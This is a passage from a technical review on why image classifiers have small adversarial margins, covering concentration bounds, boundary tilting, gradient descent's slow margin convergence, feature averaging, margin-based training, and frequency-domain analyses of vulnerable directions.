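Suppose inputs are uniform over the cube, ten classes each fill a tenth of it, and a classifier labels all of them correctly. For any one class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube. At ε = 0.5, RobustBench's ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10, at least 99.4% of the cube is within reach of those nine, by the formula. The rest, at most 0.6% of the cube, is at most 6% of the class, so the attacker succeeds on at least 94% of inputs. This holds in any number of dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a radius of 0.09 is enough for 97%.

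These theorems assume that the data fill the space, so the classes touch, whereas Yang and colleagues assume a gap between them. Ding and colleagues say that the assumption of uniformly distributed data is surely false for natural images. As a counterexample, they rounded every pixel of the MNIST digits to black or white and trained a network with a method that certifies its robustness. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, its certified error rate was at most 3%. Any two different rounded images are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, and rounding the pixels again undoes any attack smaller than 0.5.

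Even when the classes touch, an attacker's success with ℓ∞ perturbations depends on the shape of the boundary. If the first coordinate alone determined the label for the same data in the 3,072-dimensional cube, the distance between the classes would still be zero, but an attacker with a radius of 8/255 could change the class of only about 6% of the points.

Concentration can also make a classifier fragile when there is a gap between the classes, provided the classifier makes some errors. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied two concentric spheres, a high-dimensional version of the two circles above. If the radii are 1 and 2, a perfect classifier can have a margin of 0.5 everywhere. But if a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the inner sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of that sphere lies within about 0.056 of an error, however the errors are arranged.

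Bhagoji and colleagues draw the same distinction. Bounds of this kind relate a classifier's robustness to its ordinary error rate, while optimal transport describes the best classifier, which may make no errors. A gap between the classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but a classifier with 99.9% accuracy may still be far from robust. How far this applies to photographs depends on how widely the images within each class spread out, which none of these theorems determines.

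### From existence to attainment

Trained networks fall well short of what the separation of CIFAR-10 permits. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network labelled 93.8% of the clean test images correctly and none of the attacked ones at a radius of 0.031. With adversarial training, the figures were 83.5% on clean images and 43.5% on attacked ones. The best result under attack, 52.3%, came from TRADES (a form of adversarial training that penalises any change in the network's output within the radius) combined with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training. More recently, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

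The shortfall is mostly on new images. The adversarially trained network that scored 43.5% on attacked test images scored about 93% on attacked training images. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well, robust accuracy on those images rose to 99.99% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for SVHN. So a standard network can represent a classifier that is robust on the test images, but training doesn't find one without access to them.

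Robust classification can require more examples than ordinary classification, even when the classes are separated. For example, two Gaussian classes might have 10,000 features, means μ and −μ, and a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. Each coordinate of μ is a random draw with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the attacker may change every feature by 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest error that any learning rule can achieve on this kind of problem. The best possible accuracies for this example are as follows.

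| Labelled examples | No attack | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | about 91% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When μ is estimated from one example, each coordinate of the estimate is mostly noise. On clean inputs, the resulting errors largely cancel over 10,000 features. An attacker can prevent this by shifting every feature in the direction that pushes the classifier toward the wrong class.

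The two Gaussian classes overlap only negligibly. If we reverse the sign of every feature whose coordinate in μ is negative and then average all 10,000 features, the classes centre on about 0.16 and −0.16, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. About one input in 3.5 million lies more than five standard deviations from its own centre towards the other class. Without those inputs, the gap between the two classes' averages is about 0.219, so by the projection inequality the classes are at least that far apart in ℓ∞. This distance exceeds 2ε, so a linear classifier exists that has perfect robust accuracy on the remaining inputs. A single example is enough to reach near-perfect ordinary accuracy, but not to find this classifier.

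The difference grows with the number of features d. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a setting studied earlier by Schmidt and colleagues, in which the coordinates of μ shrink as d grows, at a rate that keeps the accuracy achievable from one example constant. The number of examples needed for robustness then lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. If ε shrinks in proportion to the coordinates of μ, that number grows roughly as √d.

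The distance between classes also does not predict how robust a trained network is. Ding and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 by pushing every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which moves the images farther apart but leaves them recognisable. They trained and tested networks on the altered images. At a moderate setting, ordinary accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.3%, while robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 43.2% to 78.1%. Letting the attack push pixels beyond 0 and 1 made no difference to the result, even though an attacker kept within those limits has less room to change pixels that are already near them.

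Greater distance seemed a natural explanation, so Ding and colleagues tested it on MNIST. They blurred the images to varying degrees and reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until all three versions had the same *inter-class distance*, a summary of how far each class lies from the others. The table gives robust accuracy after adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

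| Inter-class distance | Blurred | Original, lower contrast | Black-and-white, lower contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At equal distance, the blurred digits have about six times the error rate of the black-and-white ones. Ding and colleagues leave the cause open, but the pixel values explain part of it. In the top row, every pixel of a black-and-white digit is still 0.41 from mid-grey after the contrast is reduced. An attacker with a radius of 0.3 can't push any pixel past mid-grey, so a network can recover the clean image by thresholding each pixel. The same attacker can push the grey edge pixels of a blurred digit to either side of mid-grey.

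## Why training places the boundary close to the data

Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 have much smaller input margins than the distance between the classes in the training set allows. The small margins must therefore be partly due to how training selects one of the many boundaries that fit the data.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trace the small margins of linear classifiers to an angle. The *tilting angle* θ lies between the weight vector w and the line joining the two class averages. In a later article, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for two equally common classes

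average margin = ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ cos θ,

if misclassified inputs count as negative distances. The data fix the distance between the averages, so the angle alone determines the average margin. At 89 degrees it is less than 2% of the maximum.

The later article illustrates this with a two-dimensional problem in which all the images lie on one line. Suppose one class occupies the horizontal axis from −1 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1. Every straight boundary through the origin separates them, except the axis itself. With a vertical boundary, the point (1, 0) has a margin of 1. If the boundary tilts by 89 degrees, the margin drops to 0.017, but the classifier still labels every image the same way. The attacker then moves the point almost straight up or down, away from the line of images.

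A single noisy training point can cause such a tilt. Suppose the left class also contains the point (0.5, −0.1), just below the right class. A straight boundary that labels this point and all the others correctly must tilt by at least 76 degrees. Every point on the axis is then less than a quarter as far from the boundary as it would be from a vertical boundary crossing the axis at the same place.

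The penalty on ‖w‖ in a support vector machine limits this effect. A training point at distance d from the boundary (negative if the point is misclassified) has a hinge loss of max(1 − ‖w‖d, 0). If ‖w‖ is large, only misclassified points and points very close to the boundary have any loss, so training tilts the boundary to fit them. If ‖w‖ is small enough, every point has some loss, which falls linearly as d increases. Minimising the total loss then means maximising the average margin, which brings the angle close to zero.

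Tilting the boundary changes few labels if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin give an example with Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the inputs but cuts their average distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on handwritten 3s and 7s with different levels of regularisation. The angle was 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest, where the average margin was an eighth of the maximum. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Under weak regularisation, the classifier put more weight on directions in which the digits vary little.

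Preprocessing can tilt the boundary further. *Whitening* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which magnifies the directions that had very little. A regularised support vector machine trained on whitened digits had a test error of only 1.5%. But in terms of the original pixels, its weight vector was practically perpendicular to the line between the averages, and a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ altered the label. The regularisation did not prevent this because distances between whitened images do not correspond to distances between the originals.

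### High dimension alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin proposed tilting as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up in high dimension. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 to test the role of dimension. The number of inputs rose about fiftyfold, but the error rate remained 2.7%. The ℓ2 length of the change that fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

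They also built a task with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which is a change of 0.5 in ℓ∞ and about 35 in ℓ2.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, the boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise image and the boundary tilted by 87 degrees. By the formula above, the 87-degree tilt reduces the average margin from about 34 to 1.6, although the number of dimensions is the same.

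The unregularised support vector machine has the largest *minimum* margin on the training set, and gradient descent approaches the same classifier when the data are separable. Maximising the minimum margin can make the average margin much smaller when some training images are noise. High dimension still contributes, because a flat boundary can fit hundreds of noise images only if it has enough directions in which to tilt.

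Tanay and Griffin hypothesised in 2016 that deep networks are affected by a nonlinear version of the same effect. This hypothesis is harder to test because a network's boundary is curved and no single angle determines its margins.

### The last part of the margin takes exponentially long

Gradient descent also converges to the largest ℓ2 margin extremely slowly. In linear models, the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The loss gradient shrinks as the scores grow, so the weights grow only like ln t. A component that points in the wrong direction early in training can keep its size, and its share of the total weight then shrinks only like 1/ln t.

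Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove the same rate for a very small neural network. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is

max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0),

and the training set consists of the point −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Once the network labels both points correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent does converge to this boundary. But for almost all starting weights, the gap to the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

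After each neuron has come to respond to only one of the training points, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. Suppose training starts from w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5 and zero biases, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0. Under Smorodinsky and colleagues' update rules, it moves to about 0.17 within 500 steps and is still at 0.08 after a million. Reaching 0.01 would take around 10⁴⁴ steps.

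Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot efficiently maximise the margin. They doubt that larger networks would converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a small part of a large network. But in this example the margin never falls below 0.83. Slow convergence prevents the network from gaining the last few per cent of the margin, but it does not explain why a network would have only a tenth of the margin that the data allow.

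Faster methods exist for linear models. One variant of gradient descent, which scales its steps by the training loss, shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/t, and another shrinks it exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the large steps these methods take could overshoot in a nonlinear network or permanently switch off some of its neurons.

### Slow learning in low-variance directions

A classifier can lose much more of its margin if it needs a direction in which the data vary little. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training often stops before it has learned such directions properly. The 2024 draft, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, illustrates the problem with birds and insects. Most birds have longer wings than most insects, but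 some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Telling those insects from hummingbirds requires another feature, such as a beak.

Suppose wing length, measured from a suitable midpoint, runs from −2 to 18 for birds and from −18 to 2 for insects, and the beak feature is 1 for birds and −1 for insects. The classes are 2 apart, and a boundary that uses only the beak gives every animal a margin of 1. A classifier that gives wing length a weight of 1 and the beak a weight of s labels every animal correctly once s exceeds 2. The smallest margin is 0.04 at s = 2.1 and 0.80 at s = 10, and it approaches 1 as s grows. Accuracy therefore reaches 100% while the smallest margin is still far below 1.

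Gradient descent increases s slowly because it uses the same step size in every direction. The loss curves most sharply in the directions in which the data vary most, so a large step would overshoot there. The step size therefore has to be small enough for wing length, which makes progress on the beak slow.

Haldar and colleagues prove two theorems about this for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without nonlinearities. They assume that each class fills a box, that the boxes overlap in the high-variance features but not in the low-variance ones, and that the weights stay within fixed limits. To bring the high-variance weights within δ of their best values, training needs a number of steps proportional to ln(1/δ). For the low-variance weights, the number is larger by a factor of

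(σ∥/σ⊥)²,

where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the standard deviations of the high-variance and low-variance features. If one is 100 times the other, the low-variance weights take 10,000 times as many steps.

According to the other theorem, the loss falls quickly to a level that depends on how much the classes overlap in the high-variance features, then falls slowly. Haldar and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence", because the loss is small and accuracy is high while the boundary is still close to some of the data. If the classes do not overlap in the high-variance features, those features are enough for a robust classifier, and training produces one quickly.

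The factor in the first theorem can overstate the delay. In the bird example, the factor is infinite because the beak feature does not vary within a class. But the curvature of the loss depends on the average squares and products of the features, which also reflect the gap between the classes. For logistic regression starting from zero weights, the largest curvature in this example is about 290 times the smallest, which would slow training considerably but not stop it.

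The mechanism also affects only some inputs. At s = 2.1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can change the label of about 5% of the animals, all in the region where wing lengths overlap. The mechanism could explain why attacks succeed on nearly every photograph only if nearly every photograph lay close to such an overlap.

Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction that longer training makes a network more robust. They trained convolutional networks on clean images of handwritten digits and clothing for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster when they added KFAC, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat. With KFAC, accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 reached about 80% on digits and 40%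 on clothing. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 epochs without KFAC reached about 60% at a radius of 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 figure would match that of Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but the evidence for it is weak because Haldar and colleagues measured robustness only with projected gradient descent. This attack takes repeated steps along the gradient of the loss. After thousands of epochs the loss is almost flat around many images, so the attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

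The gains also disappeared when the networks used *batch normalisation*, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, which favours equal margins for all training points over the largest minimum margin.

On their account, adversarial training works because perturbing the inputs spreads them out in every direction, including those in which they hardly varied before. This reduces the ratio between the variances, so gradient descent learns the low-variance features faster.

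Haldar and colleagues recommend fitting the low-variance directions more closely, while Tanay and Griffin recommend regularisation, which fits them less closely. The right advice depends on what those directions contain. In the task with noise images, they contained chance patterns in the training set, but in the bird example they contain a real difference between the classes, and the gap is much wider than the attacker's radius. If the gap were real but narrow, as in the earlier example with class averages at ±0.05, fitting it more closely would make the classifier more fragile against any attacker with a larger radius.

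### Directions in which the data do not vary at all

Images vary little in most directions. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which all the data lie in a linear subspace and do not vary at all in the directions perpendicular to it.

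Suppose a two-layer ReLU network starts from the usual random weights, gradient descent trains only its first layer, and the training inputs all lie in a subspace. The gradient then never changes the part of the first-layer weights outside that subspace. That part keeps its random starting values, so the network's output still responds to changes outside the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues prove that, when the data leaves enough dimensions unused relative to the number of neurons, a single direction outside the subspace containing the data can change the label of any input. How far the attacker must move along that direction depends on the input. This movement takes the input farther from every image in both classes, so the distance between the classes does not limit the attack.

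If the unused dimensions and the relevant active neurons make up a constant share of the total, the length of the perturbation that changes the classification is at most a constant times the network's output. On the lowest-scoring training points, that output grows no faster than a power of ln d, while the length of an input with d coordinates of ordinary size grows like √d. For these points, the perturbation is therefore tiny relative to the input when d is very large.

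However, the constant in the bound is large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and contribute against the current label, and nearly all dimensions are unused, the bound is about 45 times the output. An input with 784 coordinates of size 1 has a length of 28, so the theorem guarantees little for images of that size.

The support vector machines in Tanay and Griffin's experiments did not have this weakness, because their boundaries never tilted into directions without variance. In Melamed and colleagues' networks, the weakness comes from the random starting weights. Smaller starting weights reduce it, as does an ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks the unused part of the weights a little at every step. If each step shrinks that part by 0.01%, a network with 3,072 inputs needs about 44,000 steps to reach the level at which the guarantee from Melamed and colleagues applies.

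When they trained networks from smaller starting weights on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, the networks became more robust to changes outside that subspace and to unrestricted attacks, but hardly any more robust to changes within it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, likewise prove that dimensions the data doesn't use make two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable to changes in those dimensions without affecting their ordinary accuracy.

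Unused dimensions cannot be the only cause. Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which reducing the number of dimensions did not make networks robust as expected, and they developed their account of overlapping classes to explain why.

### Averaging the features of many clusters

Training can also place the boundary close to the data when every direction it uses separates some inputs by a wide gap. Suppose the inputs form k tight clusters, half of them in each class. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ all have length R and are at right angles to one another, so any two are √2·R apart. A simple linear classifier adds up the centres, each multiplied by its label:

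w = y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ.

Because the centres are at right angles, the score of μⱼ is yⱼR², and the length of w is R√k. The margin at every centre is therefore

R² / (R√k) = R/√k.

For R = 10 and k = 100, the margin is 1, while half the distance between two clusters is about 7.1. No other linear classifier has a larger minimum margin on these centres. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input 0.1 along each of the 100 directions at once. This reduces the input's own feature by only 1%, but all 100 changes push the score towards the other class.

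A ReLU network can avoid this by using one neuron for each cluster. The neuron for cluster j computes the input's component along the direction of μⱼ, subtracts 2.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the outputs of one class's neurons minus the sum of the other's. Small changes along many directions have no effect because they stay below the threshold. The margin at every cluster centre is about 7.1, the largest that the distance between the clusters allows.

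Training tends not to produce such a network. According to earlier results that Smorodinsky and colleagues summarise, gradient descent with infinitely small steps (*gradient flow*) drives a two-layer ReLU network towards a solution, or at least a stationary point, of the problem of minimising the sum of the squared weights while keeping every training point's score at least 1 on the correct side. Solving this problem maximises the input margin for a linear classifier, but for a ReLU network it maximises the score relative to the size of the weights, which is a feature-space margin.

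In the example with 100 clusters, two neurons can separate the classes, one for the sum of each class's centres. They need a total squared weight of about 2.8, and their margin at every centre is 1, the same as for the linear classifier. A network with one neuron per cluster needs a total of 20, even without thresholds. The preference for small weights therefore favours the two-neuron network, which has the smaller input margin.

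Li and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern as *feature averaging*. Vardi and colleagues had proved a related result in 2022 for training sets whose points are nearly at right angles to one another, so that each point is in effect its own cluster. Melamed and colleagues describe the result as showing that a small perturbation can change the label of every training point in any network to which gradient flow might converge. The proof holds only for a strictly limited number of training points and after infinitely long training. Frei and colleagues (2023) also found settings in which gradient flow leads to a network whose margin is provably smaller than the best possible.

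Haldar and colleagues object that the attacks in Frei and colleagues' work are comparable in size to the signal, so a person would notice them. The attack is a tenth as long as the cluster centres in the worked example, and would be a hundredth as long with 10,000 clusters. How well the mechanism explains imperceptible attacks therefore depends on how many separate clusters a class of photographs contains.

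### When training does find the robust network

Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow can find robust networks on clustered data. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, the guarantee holds for shallow networks with a *polynomial ReLU*, which raises each neuron's output to a power. The activation function is therefore the assumption that changes.

In the example with 100 clusters, if each cluster has its own ordinary ReLU neuron without a threshold, the margin is only about 1.4, because an attacker can slightly raise the outputs of all 50 opposing neurons. Cubing each neuron's output increases the margin to about 7.1, still without thresholds, because small changes then contribute almost nothing.

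The power also changes which direction is most useful for a single neuron. Take a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and add up its outputs over the 50 centres of one class. With an ordinary ReLU, the total is 71 if the neuron points towards the average of the centres and 10 if it points towards a single one. With a cubed ReLU, the totals are 141 and 1,000. This suggests why training would assign neurons to separate clusters, though it doesn't prove that it does.

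The guarantee covers only gradient flow, so it does not establish how many ordinary gradient steps would be enough. Smorodinsky and colleagues' small network, which uses ordinary ReLUs, also reaches the best margin in the limit, but far too slowly to be useful in practice.

### Training for larger margins

If ordinary training doesn't maximise input margins, a designer can add them to the loss. Brooks and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The simpler one, by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), estimates the input margin as

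(score of the true class − highest other score) / (dual norm of the gradient of that difference),

and penalises estimates below a target. For a linear classifier this is the exact distance formula. For a network, it assumes that the score continues in a straight line from the input to the boundary.

The more complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses an attack called FAB to search for the nearest point on the boundary. DyART starts with ordinary training, then applies a penalty that grows exponentially as the margin shrinks. It also calculates more accurately how the margin changes when the weights change.

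Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simpler method and tested the networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They used APGD-CE, an improved form of projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with three other attacks, including one that needs no gradients. For each method that enlarges margins, the table lists the version that did best against APGD-CE.

| Training | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
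| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| … after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| … and with a strong exponential penalty | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Simpler margin loss with FAB estimates | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

AutoAttack fools the best variant of the simpler method on almost every image, so nearly all of that variant's input margins are below 8/255. Yet against APGD-CE, the same variant looks much more robust than DyART. Haldar and colleagues' 60% on CIFAR-10 comes from an attack in the same family as APGD-CE, so it could be just as misleading.

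The simpler method probably fails because of how it updates the weights. To save computation, it treats the gradient in the denominator as a constant during each update. The update therefore increases the difference between the scores without accounting for any matching growth in the gradient. Scaling up all the scores increases both in proportion and doesn't move the boundary. Larger score differences also flatten the loss that APGD-CE relies on, which makes the attack less effective.

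Networks trained with FAB's more accurate margin estimates did worse than those trained with the straight-line estimate. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it accurately calculates how the margin depends on the weights. DyART's larger margins reduced ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Brooks and colleagues left out the 10 million synthetic training images and the weight averaging that DyART's developers had used, so 33.2% probably understates what the full method can achieve.

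## Where small margins lie in image networks

A narrow gap between the classes along one direction matters only if the network relies on that direction. To find out which directions a network relies on, researchers allow only input changes within a subspace V and measure the smallest one that flips the label. The size of that change is the input's *margin in V*. It is never smaller than the ordinary input margin, because V contains only some of the possible changes.

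For a flat boundary, the margin within a subspace V is |f(x)| / ‖w_V‖, where w_V is the projection of the weight vector w onto V. If w is perpendicular to V, no change within V reaches the boundary. The projection of w onto a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space is typically √(k/n) times as long as w. In a random 30-dimensional subspace of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the margin is therefore typically about ten times the input margin.

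### One informative direction in a hundred

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured such margins on a task with a single informative direction. Each input has 100 coordinates. One depends only on the label, and the other 99 are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so the informative direction doesn't line up with any single input coordinate. A network with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 of these inputs, classified new ones perfectly. The table gives its margins at 1,000 inputs.

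| Directions open to the attacker | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The informative direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 directions perpendicular to it | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The scale of the first row is unclear. The paper defines the informative coordinate as the label times a feature size of 5, which would put the classes at 5 and −5, each 5 away from a central boundary. But it describes the median of 2.50 as half the feature size, which fits classes at 2.5 and −2.5. In that case the network's boundary is in the middle, and 2.50 is the largest margin the gap allows. The comparison between directions is the same either way.

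The contrast between 2.50 and 102.0 exaggerates how insensitive the network is to the noise. Most of the increase from 12.36 to 102.0 comes from restricting the attacker to fewer directions, since going from 99 dimensions to a random 3 multiplies a flat boundary's margin by about 5.7. It is fairer to compare the informative direction with all 99 others together, where the margin is five times as large. A flat boundary tilted by only 11 degrees would give the same ratio. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also point out that a linear model could have finite margins in the noise directions even if it separated the training data perfectly.

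They then gave networks data that could be separated across either a narrow gap or a wide one. Along one direction, the classes lie at ε and −ε, where ε is now the feature size. Along another, they alternate in twelve layers spaced 10 apart. A network can separate the layers with eleven parallel boundaries, for a margin of 5, or use a single flat boundary along the narrow direction, for a margin of at most ε.

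With ε below 0.2, the trained networks used the layers and almost ignored the narrow direction. Above 0.5, they abruptly switched to using only the narrow direction. Test accuracy was perfect throughout. Just past the switch, training therefore produces a margin of about 0.5 at most, although the data allow a margin of 5. Here a small directional gap makes the network fragile because using the wide gap requires a more complicated boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to produce decision regions in which straight paths connect the inputs of each class.

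### Margins follow the frequencies in the data

Nobody knows in advance which directions in photographs are informative, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). They measured margins in small groups of these patterns with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat, steps to it and recalculates. DeepFool may miss the shortest route to the boundary, so the measured margins are upper estimates of the true ones.

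Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had more even margins across the spectrum. To test whether the pattern came from the images or the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image. On CIFAR-10 the change was harder to see, as expected given that the margins were already nearly even. The architecture was the same before and after the swap, so the data must largely determine where the small margins lie.

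They also removed information from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the lowest 16 of the 32 frequencies in each dimension, which is a quarter of the wave patterns. A network trained on these blurred images had large margins in the removed frequencies. So did a network trained first on the ordinary images and then on the blurred ones for a few epochs. A boundary in those directions therefore lasts only as long as the training images contain something there that helps separate the classes.

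This does not contradict Melamed and colleagues' theorem about directions in which the training data do not vary, though it seems to. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, and the CIFAR-10 network was a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the margins most in the high frequencies, even though the perturbations it generated had most of their energy in the low frequencies and hardly any in the high ones. Shifting the training images slightly in some directions can thus move the boundary farther away in others. Changing a few images can have a similar effect locally. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarially perturbed copies and continued training, the boundary around those images moved much farther away in the direction of the original attack. It changed much less around unmodified images,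 and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

### The directions a network classifies with

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, searched for the informative directions themselves instead of choosing a set of wave patterns. To find the directions for "frog", for example, they take every image that the network does not label a frog and use DeepFool to move it to the frog boundary. There they compute the matrix of second derivatives of the frog score minus the score of the image's original class. They average these matrices over the images. The eigenvectors of the average are the directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the score difference curves along its direction. (Many image networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero or undefined everywhere. Jetley and colleagues estimate them from gradients at nearby points.)

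Moving an image either way along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue pushes it into the class. One such direction looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network label the deer a frog. Directions with large negative eigenvalues push images out of the class, and those with eigenvalues near zero have almost no effect over a wide range. The score changes in nearly the same way for different images, so the contributions of separate directions roughly add up. Jetley and colleagues suggest that moving either way has the same effect because contrast reverses in nature, where a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it.

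They then kept only the images' components along a limited number of directions per class. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough for the network to make the same decisions as on the full images. The flattest directions contributed far less. The paper plots these results for several networks but doesn't give a number of directions that is enough in general.

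The attacks use the same directions. Jetley and colleagues calculated how much of each adversarial perturbation's length lies in each subspace, and found that this rose with the accuracy the subspace supports. When they confined DeepFool to a subspace, it needed a small change if images projected onto that subspace were still recognisable, and a large one if they were not.

When Jetley and colleagues' networks could use only the most curved directions, their accuracy was almost identical on training and test images, so these directions carry patterns that also hold for new images. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries instead fitted chance patterns. In Jetley and colleagues' networks, overfitting appears mainly in the less curved directions, where the networks are also less vulnerable.

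These experiments support the idea that networks are fragile along the directions they use to classify. To some extent this must be true, since any classifier's score changes along the directions it uses. A linear classifier uses the direction of its weight vector w, which is also the direction of the shortest attack, whether its margin is 0.1 or 5. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the small margins lie than of why they are small, and they don't measure the gap between the classes along each direction.

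### Removing the vulnerable directions

If attacks use certain directions, a designer might try to filter those directions out of the input. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images. They removed fine detail from each image by shrinking it from 227 pixels on a side and enlarging it again, then classified the result. They attacked the original network with DeepFool and gave the perturbed images to the network with this filter, then repeated the test with the perturbations multiplied by a constant. The last three columns give the share of images whose label changed.

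| Reduced to | Accuracy | Original attack | Attack × 2 | Attack × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 88.3% |

The filter weakens the original attack but moderately reduces accuracy. Making the attack ten times larger restores most of its success, though its length is still only about 2% of the image's. An attack designed around the filter can do better still. Jetley and colleagues found that an attack confined to the directions the filter keeps is as effective as the original was against the unfiltered network. They conclude that suppressing vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy.

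How much accuracy blurring removes depends heavily on whether the designer retrains the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was only 27.5% accurate on the blurred images, so it relied on the fine detail. A network trained on blurred images from the start reached 89.7% accuracy, about three percentage points less than an ordinary network achieves on CIFAR-10. The high frequencies were therefore useful but mostly replaceable. Retraining on blurred images removes the weakness at high frequencies, though an attacker can still use the low frequencies.

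### When one subspace fools many inputs

If different images share their vulnerable directions, an attacker can prepare a perturbation without seeing the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with *universal adversarial perturbations*. According to Jetley and colleagues, each is a single pattern that fools a given network on a large fraction of a dataset, and some also work on other architectures. Universal perturbations are typically much larger than a perturbation made for one image, and they tend to move images into just a few classes, which makes sense if each direction is tied to a particular class.

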